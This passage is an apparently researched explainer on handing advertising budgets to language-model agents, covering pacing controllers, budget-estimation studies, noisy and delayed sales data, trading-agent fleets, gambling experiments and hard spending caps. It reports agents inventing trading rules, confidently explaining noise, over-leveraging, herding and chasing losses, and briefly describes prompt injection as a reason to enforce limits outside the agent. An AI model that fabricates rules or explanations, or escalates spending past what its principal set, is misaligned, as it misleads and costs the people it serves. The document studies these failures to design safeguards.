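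The drawback is that such a controller tracks only money. In the same study's experiments, it is designed only to keep spending close to schedule, so it may win many auctions at bad prices. A chart showing that spending matched the plan is therefore weak evidence that the purchases were worth making.

The plan can also be wrong. The controller in *Fine-Tuning Autobidders with Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Safin, Khirianova and colleagues, 2026) uses expected traffic to forecast how much money will remain at the end of the campaign. Suppose half the retailer's budget is left at noon, but 65% of the day's traffic is still to come. A controller that followed the clock would detect no problem. But in the last hour, 4% of the budget went on 4% of the traffic. At that rate, the rest of the day would need 65% of the budget, so the traffic-based controller forecasts a shortfall of 15% of the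 budget and lowers the bid.

Machine learning can improve controllers without replacing them, and none of the methods described here requires a language model. Safin and colleagues train a small neural network that adjusts, within fixed bounds, only how strongly the controller reacts to its forecast. *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (2026) describes a production system that learns the controller settings for each campaign. For small budgets, where one purchase can look like a large deviation, *Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing* (2025) proposes sorting deviations into bands and changing the bid in steps that depend on the band.

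### Whether language models can track a budget

An agent that manages campaigns still needs to judge roughly whether the money will last, because it may have to decide whether to start another campaign or ask for more funds. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in five models: GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 235B.

They used four kinds of task. In three, the models solved box-pushing puzzles, searched for answers to questions that take several steps, or fixed software bugs. The budget for these was set in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, which determine its running cost. In the fourth, the models ran a simulated warehouse business with limits on money, time and storage space.

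The researchers let each model work without a budget and recorded the run. They then replayed the recording to the same model up to a given turn and asked how much more it would need to finish. The model had to give a range or say that the task was impossible within the budget. This let the researchers measure the quality of the estimates separately from the quality of the work, and the two were only weakly related, with a correlation of about 0.35. An operator therefore can't assume that the most capable agent is also the best at estimating how much more it will need.

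In all 20 model-task pairings, the estimates were too low more often than too high. Weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones. On runs that eventually failed, the models still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was spent. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when little of the budget was left to save.

The warehouse task is the closest to advertising. Lin and colleagues built it from 22 weeks of sales records from an American electronics distributor. The model starts with $500,000 in cash and no stock, and every two weeks it decides what to order, how to ship it and whether to borrow. It has to spend money long before any sales income arrives. To test the estimates, the researchers added a cash target and three resource limits to each run after it was recorded, choosing them so that half the runs met them and half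 did not.

The models' ranges contained the true figure between 17% and 50% of the time. Lin and colleagues compared the midpoints of these ranges with a simple extrapolation, which assumes each remaining turn will use as much as the average turn so far. If a business has spent $300,000 in four turns and has seven left, the extrapolation predicts it will spend another $525,000. The models' midpoints were usually more accurate than the extrapolation for storage space, especially early in a run. For money, the results were mixed, and the extrapolation was often about as good.

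The models' warnings had some value. Stopping each run at the model's first "impossible" warning would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. In the warehouse, the first warning often came early, and stopping then would have saved 42% to 91%. But the models gave false alarms in 4% to 15% of the checks on warehouse runs that later succeeded.

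Those rates are high for an hourly check. If each check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, hourly checks would wrongly stop 71% of healthy campaigns within a day. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in the same few runs, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, a single warning from the model justifies checking the spending figures but isn't enough to shut a campaign down.

Training helped more on some tasks than on others. A small model's accuracy at judging whether a puzzle was still solvable within the budget rose from 26% to about 90%, but after further training the cost ranges it predicted still contained the true cost only 47% of the time. Training on warehouse costs worked better, with 79% of ranges containing the true cost. However, models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their score on another, so an agent trained to forecast costs in one business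 may need retraining for another.

These results probably understate what current models can do, because the five models are no longer the newest and the researchers ran them with reasoning switched off or set low. Estimating costs from a recording also differs from controlling live bids. But the models' underestimates are worrying for a budget holder, because an agent that underestimates what the rest of the day will cost may bid too high in the morning.

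### When money is left over

Language models can also underspend. The text-only bidder in the *LBM* experiments left about a quarter of its budget unused. The next table adds an overcautious bidder to the worked example.

| Strategy | Spent | Value won | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full bids until the money runs out | $6,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| Full bids in a quarter of the auctions | $6,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
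| A quarter of value, all day | $1,500 | $12,000 | $10,500 |
| Half of value, all day | $6,000 | $24,000 | $18,000 |

The overcautious bidder wins half the value it could have. It still does better than the bidder that ran out of money, because both win the same value but the overcautious one keeps $4,500. Underspending loses the retailer sales, but it is usually the cheaper mistake and the easier one to reverse.

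Leaving part of the budget unspent is sometimes correct. If the retailer's budget were $30,000, full bids would spend only $24,000 in the day. To spend the other $6,000, the retailer would have to bid above its value and pay more for each extra impression than it was worth. A controller that raises bids whenever spending falls behind will do this unless it has an upper limit. This is another reason to cap the multiplier at 1, and an agent should never have "spend the whole budget" as its goal.

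The risk is greatest near the end of a period. If $2,000 remains with an hour to go, the retailer can usefully spend only $1,000 of it. A system judged on how much of the budget it used would try to spend the rest.

### When a daily budget is not a daily limit

Platforms pace spending themselves, so the daily budget an agent enters may not limit what it spends that day. According to Google's *About spending limits*, Google can bill most campaigns up to twice their average daily budget on any one day, and up to 30.4 times that budget in a month, so that it can spend more on days with good traffic and less on others. Advertisers can't opt out or use the average daily budget as a fixed daily cap, according to Google's *About overdelivery and your average daily budget*.

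If the retailer lets an agent set a daily budget of up to $12,000, Google may therefore charge $24,000 in a day, and the unchecked weekend could cost $48,000 instead of the expected $24,000. Google absorbs any excess above its own limits. If a campaign with a $20 daily limit receives $23 worth of clicks, the advertiser pays $20. An agent that reads the cost of the clicks instead of the billed cost will get the wrong total.

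Meta allows spending of up to 75% more than the daily budget in a day. If the advertiser also lets groups of ads share their budgets, a group with a $10 budget can spend up to $21 in a day.

Changing the budget creates further risks, and an agent may change it far more often than a person would. According to *How budget changes take effect*, Google bases the daily limit on the highest budget set that day. If an agent mistakenly raises the retailer's budget from $10,000 to $50,000 and corrects the error a minute later, the limit remains $100,000 until the day ends. Restoring the lower budget should still slow spending, but it doesn't restore the $20,000 limit that day.

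Changing the daily budget resets the monthly limit to the amount already spent plus the new daily budget for each remaining day. Suppose a campaign with a $10,000 daily budget spends $20,000 on each of the first 15 days of a 30-day month. It has used $300,000 and is close to its monthly limit of $304,000. If the agent now raises the daily budget by one dollar, the published formula gives a new limit of $450,015. Fifteen such days in a row are unlikely, but an agent that adjusts budgets daily can't treat 30.4 times the original daily budget as the most a month will cost.

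Platforms can also change the rules while a campaign is running. Since June 1, 2026, Google has tried to spend the full monthly amount even when a campaign runs only on certain days of the week. For a campaign with a $100 daily budget and 20 active days a month, Google's monthly spending target rose from $2,000 to $3,040 without any change to the campaign's settings.

For some campaigns lasting between 3 and 90 days, the advertiser can set a total budget instead of a daily one. Google describes the total budget as a hard cap. This sets a much clearer limit on the maximum loss, but the campaign could spend a large share of the money in one day. An operator who needs both limits has to enforce one of them with separate software.

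### What to leave to the algorithm

An algorithm should adjust the multiplier. The task requires only the payments so far and the money and time remaining, it must be done quickly, and there are proofs of how well simple rules perform. A language model that corrects bids once an hour, as in Cai and colleagues' system, could leave a bad multiplier in place for an hour, which loses 2.3% of the day's value in the worked example. Software should also calculate when the money will run out and give the agent the result, since a simple extrapolation often forecasts costs about as well as the models did.

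The language model can help plan spending, because information in a brief or a stock list can help decide how much to spend now and how much to save. For example, if the agent reads that a sale starts on Friday, it can propose holding back $2,000 for that day. Once software has checked that the plan fits the budget, the controller can follow it without the agent setting any bids.

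## Reacting to volatile prices and noisy results

A spending plan depends on forecasts of prices and sales, and some hours will turn out worse than forecast. A bad hour may be due to chance, to sales that have not come in yet because customers buy days after they click, or to a change in the market, such as a rival starting a clearance sale. An agent should ignore chance variation, wait for late sales and respond to a real change, but it can rarely tell from one hour's figures which of these it is dealing with.

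### Random noise

Suppose the shoe retailer's campaign spends $200 an hour and averages four sales an hour, which meets its target of $50 per sale. If customers buy independently of one another and the average stays the same, the chance of exactly *k* sales in an hour follows the Poisson formula, e⁻⁴ × 4ᵏ / *k*!. The chance is 1.8% for no sales and 7.3% for one, so about 9% of hours, or roughly two a day, bring one sale or none. In those hours the cost per sale looks like $200 or more, although nothing is wrong. Another 5% of hours bring eight sales or more, and the cost per sale looks like $25 or less, although the campaign's average hasn't changed.

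An agent that reacts to these hours loses sales. Suppose it cuts bids by 20% after each hour with one sale or none, and raises them by 20% after each hour with eight or more. On an average day it makes 2.2 cuts and 1.2 increases, which leaves bids about 23% lower. Lower bids win fewer impressions and sales, so more hours end with one sale or none and the agent cuts again.

Looking at a longer period reduces false alarms and catches more real problems. The table shows what happens if the agent suspects a fault whenever sales are at or below a threshold.

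| Period | Expected sales | Threshold | False alarms | Chance of catching a halving of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 | 1 | 2.2 a day | 41% |
| 6 hours | 24 | 15 | 1 a week | 84% |
| 24 hours | 96 | 70 | 1 in ten months | 99.9% |

Waiting delays the response to a real drop in sales. If sales have halved, the retailer spends $200 an hour for two sales, $100 more than its target allows, so waiting a full day costs it an extra $2,400. Real sales also rise and fall with the time of day, so a fixed hourly threshold would give even more false alarms than the table suggests.

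Language models make noisy results more dangerous because they can offer explanations for them. In Levelbrook's *The Number Was Green, So the Agent Stayed Quiet* (2026), a software engineer who built an agent to analyse campaigns says that a capable model, asked why a channel with six conversions did badly, will confidently offer a plausible cause, such as tired advertisements. In the engineer's agent, ordinary code withholds any verdict on a channel with fewer than about 25 conversions or a campaign with fewer than 100. One campaign earned $3.11 for each dollar spent, against a goal of $3, but the agent gave no verdict because the campaign had only 19 conversions.

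The engineer calls these thresholds simple heuristics, and they are quite lenient. If the retailer spends $1,250 and makes 25 sales, each sale appears to cost $50, but the 95% confidence interval runs from $34 to $77. With 100 sales at the same apparent cost, the interval is still $41 to $61. An agent that has passed both checks can't tell a campaign that costs $45 per sale from one that costs $55.

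### Sales that arrive late

Advertisers pay for a click almost immediately, but Google can report the resulting conversion up to 90 days later. Recent results therefore include all the spending but only some of the sales. *MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) used data from the advertising company Criteo in which 45.6% of conversions over a 12-day period came within the first day.

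If the retailer's customers behaved the same way, a day's spending of $4,800 would eventually bring 96 sales, but only 44 within the first day. The cost per sale would look like about $110 instead of $50. Collecting more clicks would reduce random noise, but it doesn't correct this error, which always makes the cost look too high. An agent that judges each campaign on yesterday's figures will see a bad result every day and keep cutting spending.

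People make this mistake too. In PPC Land's *Google expert warns against premature campaign evaluation pitfalls*, Google account executive Konstantinos Papadopoulos warns that advertisers often raise a budget, see worse figures a week later and reverse the decision. In his example, an advertiser who checks the cost per sale for 23–30 June sees $200 on 1 July but $50 on 7 July, with the same spending. He recommends leaving out the days that Google marks as incomplete. Newman (2026), in *Building an AI agent for ad management*, lists conversion delay, confident mistakes and noisy alerts among the difficulties of building an agent that advertisers can trust.

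Software can correct for the delay by dividing recorded sales by the share that has usually arrived by then. Here, 44 divided by 0.456 gives a forecast of about 96 sales. Google Ads offers this kind of forecast for some campaigns, according to Google's *About conversion lag reporting*. But the correction magnifies noise, since each extra sale on the first day raises the forecast by 2.2. It also assumes that customers take as long to buy as they did before, which a one-day discount could change.

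Tejera Vicente and colleagues use a more careful method. They divide the time after an advertisement appears into windows, and for each window they estimate the chance of a conversion if none has happened yet. With three windows, the chance of an eventual conversion is

1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)(1 − *h*₃)

where *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃ are the chances for each window. If these are 1%, 0.5% and 0.5%, the total is about 2%. The software doesn't count a customer as lost in a window until that window has ended. It can still learn from the shortest window within days, without waiting for the full period to pass.

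### Two fleets of trading agents

Delay matters less in trading because a trader can see what a position is worth at any moment, but prices are far more volatile. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) give the best record so far of language-model agents spending money in such conditions, in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. They work at DX Research Group, which built both groups of agents, and much of what they report is unflattering to it.

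| | First fleet | Second fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Real ETH, a cryptocurrency | Mostly paper accounts of $10,000, plus a small amount of real money |
| Period | 21 days, February to March 2026 | 69 days, June to August 2026 |
| Agents | 3,505 user-funded vaults | 91 to 117 active at a time |
| Market | 12 memecoins | About 100 perpetual futures |

Memecoins are cryptocurrencies that people trade mainly as jokes or fads. Perpetual futures are contracts that track an asset's price and let traders bet more than they have deposited. In both fleets, users set preferences and wrote instructions, and the agents chose the trades.

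16.2% of the real-money vaults finished in profit. The median return was 0.492, which apparently means the typical vault ended with about half its starting value. Yet users withdrew 92% of the ETH they had deposited. Both figures could be right if the larger vaults lost a much smaller share of their value, but the study doesn't explain the difference.

#### How the surrounding software shaped behaviour

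In the real-money fleet, users set their preferences with sliders from 1 to 5. An earlier paper on the same fleet, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), reports that agents traded in 2.8% of their decisions at the lowest activity setting and 16.8% at the highest.

Small changes to the prompt also had large effects. In tests before the launch, the team moved one sentence about the 2.3% trading fee from the eighth paragraph to the first, and the share of reasoning traces that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. The test agents also invented rules, and some treated the time since their last trade as a signal. Rewriting the prompt cut the share of sell decisions that cited an invented rule from 57% to 3%. With real money, fabrications still appeared in 13.3% of trades at first and 6.1% three weeks later.

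In one test, a token's price crashed while the market's rules entitled its holders to compensation. The agents misread the crash as a sign that their investment had failed and placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours. The team fixed this by explaining the compensation to the agents before showing them the price.

In the second, mostly paper fleet, the risk slider largely determined how much the agents borrowed. The display also influenced what they bought. It listed the three assets that had risen most, and the agents bought the third 1.75 times as often as the unlisted fourth. An operator who wants an agent to ignore short-term price jumps could start by not displaying them.

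Agents can also create volatility. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active real-money vaults bought the same token within an hour. Their agents ran the same model on the same market data without communicating, and each purchase made the token look more popular to the next agent.

#### Risk-taking and exits

The findings on risk come from the second fleet's paper and real-money accounts, analysed together. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how much the asset's price had varied over the previous 24 hours. Volatility was 5.7 times as high in the most volatile group as in the least volatile, but median leverage was 5 in every group. The agents even took somewhat larger positions in the more volatile assets.

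With leverage of 5, a trader bets $5 for every dollar deposited, so a 20% fall wipes out the deposit. The exchange closes the position at or before that point, which is called liquidation. If hourly price movements were independent, a typical daily movement would be about 1.5% in the calmest group and about 8.6% in the wildest, where a 20% fall is a realistic danger. Liquidations rose from 0.7% of positions in the calmest group to 4.3% in the wildest. To keep the risk equal, the agents would have had to reduce their leverage from 5 to about 0.9 in the wildest group.

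Only 3.2% of positions ended in liquidation, but these caused 74% of gross losses. Asking agents to state how far the price was from liquidation didn't solve the problem. Agents that stated it took positions just as large, and the exchange liquidated 5.8% of those positions, compared with 1.2% for the other agents. The statement probably didn't cause the extra losses, since agents with aggressive strategies may have been more likely to make it, but it clearly wasn't enough to restrain them. Software that lowers leverage as volatility rises wouldn't depend on the agent to limit its own risk.

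The agents also sold badly. Within 24 hours, 43.2% of positions were at some point at least 3% ahead, but almost half of those closed at a loss. This comparison is a little harsh, because volatile prices often rise and fall back by chance, and nobody can reliably sell at the top. A fairer comparison is with a fixed rule that sells automatically if the price moves 2% against the agent or 4% in its favour. The rule improved the result by an average of 0.39% of the position's size (95% interval roughly 0.2% to 0.6%), or about $20 on a $5,000 position.

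About 60% of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations. The rule did not make the fleet profitable, and neither did any of the 15 other exit rules the team tried. Its benefit in real trading may also differ, because the paper accounts assumed that every order went through at the displayed price. In a fast-moving market, an automatic sale can happen well below its trigger price. The rule also gives no protection if the protective order is missing, and in one 48-hour period a software error left 24 of 35 new positions without one.

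#### No trading edge

Neither fleet showed any ability to predict prices. The second had lost $217,000 by late July, mostly on paper, and would have lost $148,000 without fees. Over four days in August, its agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. That sample came from a leaderboard, so it may overrepresent successful traders.

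The agents tended to buy what had just risen, treating a movement that was already over as one that would continue. In the second fleet, the price rose by an average of 1.4% in the four hours before a purchase, then showed no clear movement in the next four. In the real-money fleet, the more a token had risen before a purchase, the worse it did afterwards.

Newer models may not solve this. The team replayed 416 past situations with three leading models from mid-2026 and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. Some of the noise came from the agents. When the team repeated a situation and required a trade, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases, and two Qwen models did so in 90% or more. Luck also makes success hard to judge. Two identical set-ups ran on schedules 15 minutes apart, and one lost $88 while the other gained $21.

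An advertising agent can be useful without predicting prices, so the lack of a predictive edge matters less here than the insensitivity to volatility. An agent that changes bids by the same 20% whether a campaign makes four sales a day or 400 makes a similar mistake.

### Do language models chase losses?

A gambler who raises the stakes to win back lost money is chasing losses. Lee, Shin and colleagues tested six small or older models for this behavior on a simulated slot machine (*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, 2025). Each model started with $100 and could stop at any time. A bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so every dollar bet lost 10 cents on average.

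When every bet was $10, each model went bankrupt in at most 3.1% of games. When the models could bet anything from $5 to $100, their bankruptcy rates ranged from 5% to 72%. With these variable bets, the share of remaining money that a model bet rose by an average of 58% after a loss. At that rate, a model that bet $10 of its $100 and lost would next bet about $14. With fixed bets, the share rose by 10%, only because less money remained.

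A further test on Llama 3.1 8B varied how much control the model had over its stake. The model went bankrupt in 2% of games with a fixed $70 stake, 5% when it chose its own stake once, up to $70, and 85% when it could choose again every round. Loss-chasing only partly explains the increase. With a fixed stake, the model usually stopped after its first loss, but when it could change the stake, it played about 16 rounds of a game designed to lose money. For someone delegating a budget, an agent that keeps spending on a losing campaign may be as dangerous as one that raises the stakes.

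In another gambling task, asking the models to set their own profit goals raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. The models often raised these goals during play. Telling them to maximize their reward had no such effect. An agent with spending authority should therefore work towards a target that the principal sets and the agent cannot change.

Other experiments gave mixed results. In poker games with shrinking resources, *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some models became more cautious and others hardly changed. In a simulated stock market, *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) found that strongly loss-averse agents were more likely to keep their trading style after losses. An operator therefore can't assume that a model will become careful when it loses money, though these results don't establish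 that current models will chase losses with an advertising budget.

### When to hold and when to fall back

Minimum waiting times prevent most reactions to noise and late sales. Google recommends changing bids by 20% and waiting a week between changes, or less time if an ad group has more than about 100 conversions a day. Google's autobidder also needs up to about 50 conversions or three conversion cycles to adjust, according to *Duration of the learning period for campaigns and what affects it*. A conversion cycle is the time from click to conversion. The retailer makes 50 sales in half a day, but if customers take a week to buy, three cycles last three weeks. Frequent manual changes to budgets or targets restart this learning period (Fernandez, 2026, *Google rewrote its Google Ads conversion measurement doc*), so the autobidder might never finish learning if an agent adjusts the target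 every day.

If sales really do halve just after a change, the retailer overpays by $16,800 during the week before the agent may act again. Limiting each change to 20% slows the response further, because weekly cuts don't bring bids below half their original level until the fourth cut, three weeks after the first. Neither rule should delay an emergency cut or pause, and the same applies to the limit on bid changes in Wu and colleagues' system.

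The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, can detect a real change sooner by keeping a score of the evidence that conditions have changed. To detect a halving of the retailer's sales from four an hour to two, software adds 2 − 0.69*k* to the score after each hour with *k* sales, and resets the score to zero whenever it turns negative. The amount added is the logarithm of how many times likelier *k* sales are at an average of two an hour than at four. An hour without sales adds 2, and an ordinary hour with four sales subtracts about 0.8.

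With an alarm threshold of 7, false alarms occur on average at most once every six weeks. The test detects a halving of sales after about half a day and a complete stop after four hours, but it would usually miss a 10% decline because the score would still tend to fall. The software must also adjust expected sales for the time of day. Late sales delay the alarm.

A good reason to leave this detection to software is that some models can be slow to adapt when conditions change. In *CogJev* (2026), models chose repeatedly between two options, and the better option sometimes changed. Between 15 and 19 rounds after a change, three models chose the newly better option more than 80% of the time, but four others did so only 43% to 55% of the time. Another model chose the same option in all 800 rounds.

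*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) describes a method that follows a stable policy and restarts learning only when a detector finds a shift in average results. The method performed well in simulations, even when conditions drifted gradually. It also makes some forced choices to keep collecting data on the alternatives. An advertiser also has to spend money to get such data, because a campaign that has stopped completely produces no evidence that conditions have improved.

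If the model fails, the system can keep the campaign running on the conventional bid or the last valid settings, but it will miss anything the model would have detected in the stock list. The system should therefore use this fallback only for a set time, perhaps a day, and then pause the campaign unless a person extends the time limit.

The right response to stale data depends on which figures are missing. If the tracking on the retailer's checkout page breaks, the report shows no sales while customers keep buying. Google warns that a sudden drop in tracking signals can make its own bidding software reduce spending, and an agent that also cut bids would reduce it further. The agent should leave its settings unchanged while software compares the report with the shop's order records. If the spending figures are out of date, the software should stop buying ads, because it can no longer determine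 how close the campaign is to its limit. The retailer loses an average of four sales for each hour of that pause.

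## Limits the agent cannot change

A pause like this has to come from software that the agent cannot overrule. A good model will usually follow a prompt instruction such as "never spend more than $12,000 a day", but it may misread a figure, rely on a spending report that is hours old, or give the instruction too little weight. The instruction's effect can also depend on its position in the prompt, as Barton and colleagues found with their sentence about trading fees.

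The model may also read a web page containing instructions to do something else, an attack known as prompt injection. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a standard for purchases by AI agents. Its *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can currently prevent such attacks, and therefore treats every language model as a potential attacker.

In *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control*, Brinsa (2026) describes a budget instruction as a request and a spending cap in the platform that executes the purchase as a control. If the cap is $12,000 and the agent asks for $50,000, the platform refuses, whatever led the agent to ask. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, which mostly concerns what agents cost to run, similarly recommends enforcing budgets outside the agent's control loop and checking them before each call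 instead of sending an alert afterwards.

A platform's cap is a hard limit only if the agent cannot raise it. If the agent's login can edit the daily budget, that budget limits the autobidder but not the agent. The operator can solve this by placing a gateway between the agent and the platform that holds the login, checks each request against the limits and forwards only the requests that comply. The gateway gives no protection if the agent can find the platform password elsewhere.

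### From credentials to the stop switch

An agent's credentials should give it access to only one account. If an agency manages 40 clients through a single login and each client has a $12,000 daily ceiling, an agent with that login could lose $480,000 in a day. Brinsa would also limit each agent's access to what its job requires, so that a monitoring agent can only read data and a setup agent can prepare a campaign but not activate it. An agent that spends money needs permission that specifies whose budget it may use.

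A total cap limits what the whole assignment can cost, which a daily ceiling can't do because it resets every midnight. The cap has to cover all of the agent's campaigns together, since five campaigns with separate $12,000 ceilings allow $60,000. Where Google runs the bidding and may charge twice the daily budget, the gateway should count each dollar of daily budget as two. To keep a day's charges to $12,000 or less, it would allow daily budgets totaling at most $6,000.

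An hourly cap limits how fast the agent can spend. Without one, a faulty agent could spend the day's $12,000 budget before anyone checks the account.

A maximum bid catches errors in a single price. If a misplaced decimal point turns a $4 bid into $40 in a first-price auction, the retailer pays ten times what it intended. A maximum of $5 would stop that bid. Software has to apply the maximum after every other adjustment.

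The operator can also restrict the agent to a list of permitted sellers that someone other than the agent maintains. This prevents the agent from paying a newly created website, but not from making a poor purchase from a seller on the list.

A rate limit on actions is mainly useful against loops. Suppose the agent creates a campaign with a $1,000 budget, receives no confirmation because of a network fault, and tries again every minute. After an hour it has created 60 campaigns that can spend $60,000 in total. A limit of five new campaigns a day would hold that to $5,000. AWS recommends slowing an agent down when its usage stays high and cutting it off when usage is out of control. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which sets standards for algorithmic trading, is stricter. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch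 itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.

The last limit is a stop switch, which must pause the campaigns, revoke the agent's credentials and cancel any outstanding bids and offers. Switching off the agent is not enough, because the autobidder keeps bidding with the last settings it received, and a fallback to conventional bidding would deliberately keep the autobidder running. A bid in a display auction expires within about a second, but a keyword bid in search advertising stands until someone removes it, and an accepted offer for next week's impressions also remains in place.

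European trading firms must be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, on every market. They must also know which algorithm sent each order. A retailer that doesn't label its agent's campaigns in this way may have to stop all its advertising to stop the agent. Stopping the agent also doesn't recover money for impressions the retailer has already won.

### Reserving money before a bid goes out

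Software that checks only the money already spent can let a campaign exceed its cap. Suppose the retailer has a $10,000 cap, has spent $9,000, and has fifty open bids of $20 each. The agent then spends the last $1,000 on a block of impressions from a publisher. The software blocks further bids, but the fifty earlier ones are still open. If they all win, the retailer will have spent $11,000.

To prevent this, the software has to reserve the money first:

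1. Before a bid goes out, it calculates the available money, which is the cap minus what the retailer has spent and what it has reserved.
2. If the bid fits, it reserves the full amount and sends the bid. Otherwise it refuses.
3. If the bid loses, it releases the reservation. If the bid wins, it records the price as spent and releases the rest.
4. If no answer arrives, it keeps the reservation until the exchange can no longer charge for the bid.

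In the example, the fifty bids reserve $1,000, so nothing is available and the software refuses the publisher's offer. The first two steps must run as a single operation, because otherwise two servers could count the same $20 as available and both spend it. A bidder without time to check a central ledger can instead give each server a fixed share of the remaining budget in advance.

Bids of $20 are realistic for expensive search clicks. Display bids are much smaller, and fifty of them at $5 per thousand impressions come to 25 cents. A large bidder with 100,000 such bids open would still have $500 at risk.

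Reserving the full amount of each bid makes the software refuse many harmless bids near the end of the budget. If one bid in ten wins, $1,000 of reserved money buys about $100 of advertising. An operator could reserve just a tenth of each bid, but spending could then exceed the cap if more bids win than expected. The European trading rules don't allow this, since a firm has to count every order against its limits as soon as it sends the order.

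### How much a fault can cost

With these limits in place, the operator can calculate the largest loss from a fault:

*largest loss* = *hourly cap* × *hours until the spending stops*

The loss from a fault cannot exceed what remains under the total cap. The retailer's $12,000 daily ceiling is $500 an hour if spread evenly. At that rate, a fault that someone notices and stops after 40 minutes costs $333, while one that starts when the last employee goes home and runs for nine hours overnight costs $4,500.

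These figures assume that the software enforces the cap evenly, at about $8.33 a minute. Many simple counters reset on the hour, so a faulty agent could spend $500 at 1:59 and another $500 at 2:00. A 40-minute fault could then cost $1,000. A nine-hour period can include parts of ten clock hours, which raises the overnight figure to $5,000.

The operator can also start from the loss it can afford. If the retailer can accept losing $1,500 over a nine-hour night, it needs either an hourly cap of about $167 or, with a constant hourly cap of $500, a way to stop a fault within three hours. The lower cap may do no harm at night, since the retailer in the pacing example spends only $125 in a quiet hour.

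The loss in the formula depends on when the spending stops, which can be long after an alert goes out. European trading firms must generate alerts within five seconds of the event. In five seconds, a fault that spends $500 an hour costs 69 cents. If nobody reads the alert until morning, nine hours later, the fault costs $4,500.

### Knight Capital

Ignored warnings contributed to one of the most expensive software failures in trading, at the American brokerage firm Knight Capital. On August 1, 2012, Knight's order-routing software ran out of control. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2013), traced the fault to a function that Knight no longer used but had left in the software. A 2005 code change had made this function defective. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code incorrectly, and some customer orders then triggered the old function, which could not detect that an order was already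 complete.

In 45 minutes, Knight's router sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. When it stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and was short $3.15 billion in 74 others, according to the SEC order that Courthouse News quotes. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails identifying an error in the router. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The firm also had a risk-monitoring tool but had not connected it to order entry, as Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains. Orders therefore kept going out after Knight had passed its own capital threshold.

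The SEC faulted Knight for having no control that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones at the point where orders left its system. Even a loose limit of 100 outgoing orders per customer order would have held the total from the 212 customer orders to 21,200. A similar check works for an advertising agent. If the agent submits a change to one campaign and the platform reports changes to 30, software can pause the account without diagnosing the cause.

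### Who must control the checks

Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under Rule 15c3-5, which dates from 2010. The rule applies to brokers and dealers that have direct access to a securities market or give customers access. It requires them to reject any order that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital threshold (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). They must also reject apparent duplicates and orders with unreasonable prices or sizes, and give market access only to accounts they have approved. The firm must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

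The firm must keep the financial checks under its "direct and exclusive control". The National Law Review reports that a firm may use another company's software for them, including the exchange's, if it examines the software properly and keeps exclusive control. *Market Access Rule*, from the industry's self-regulator FINRA, describes firms that wrongly let an exchange set their financial thresholds without their involvement.

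The European regulation requires much the same of investment firms that trade by algorithm. A firm must check each order's price, value and volume before the order enters the market, and must limit how many messages it sends. If the firm lets clients trade through its connection, their orders must pass through the firm's own checks, and only the firm may change the limits. In exceptional circumstances the firm can let a blocked order through, but only for that trade, and only after the risk department has verified it and a designated person has authorized it. Markets must also run their own price and size checks, as the UK regulator's handbook sets out (FCA, *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*), so a faulty order faces at least two sets of checks.

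Neither rule covers advertising, and ad platforms have no comparable duty to check an advertiser's finances before accepting a bid. One reason is that the danger to others is much smaller. In explaining the rule, SEC staff cite the risk to other market participants and the stability of the financial system. A runaway ad campaign may raise rivals' prices for a few hours, but the advertiser bears most of the loss.

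That justifies lighter regulation, but it also leaves the advertiser with less protection than a trader has. A broker is responsible for its customers' trades, so it has a reason to stop a bad one, whereas an advertising platform collects the money from a mistaken purchase. IAB Tech Lab, the industry's technical body, has begun to write standards for agents, and Brinsa reports that these include approval gates and price verification for some actions. However, the latest version is still a draft for public comment, and adoption would be voluntary.

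### Meta's overspending fault

In April 2023 a fault at Meta tested the limits that advertisers had set on its platform. According to AdExchanger's *This Is What Caused Meta's Overspending Glitch*, many advertisers combined a tight cap on the cost per conversion with a loose daily budget, sometimes 10 to 20 times what they expected to spend. The loose budget let their advertising continue during a rush of profitable sales, such as one that might follow a celebrity praising a company's pillowcases on television.

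On Sunday, April 23, Meta's software stopped applying advertisers' cost caps and paid very high prices for nearly worthless impressions. One account usually spent $2,000 to $3,000 on a Sunday but had a daily budget of $50,000. By 9 a.m. it had spent $60,000, with almost no visits to the advertiser's site. Some estimates put the total overspending at tens of millions of dollars.

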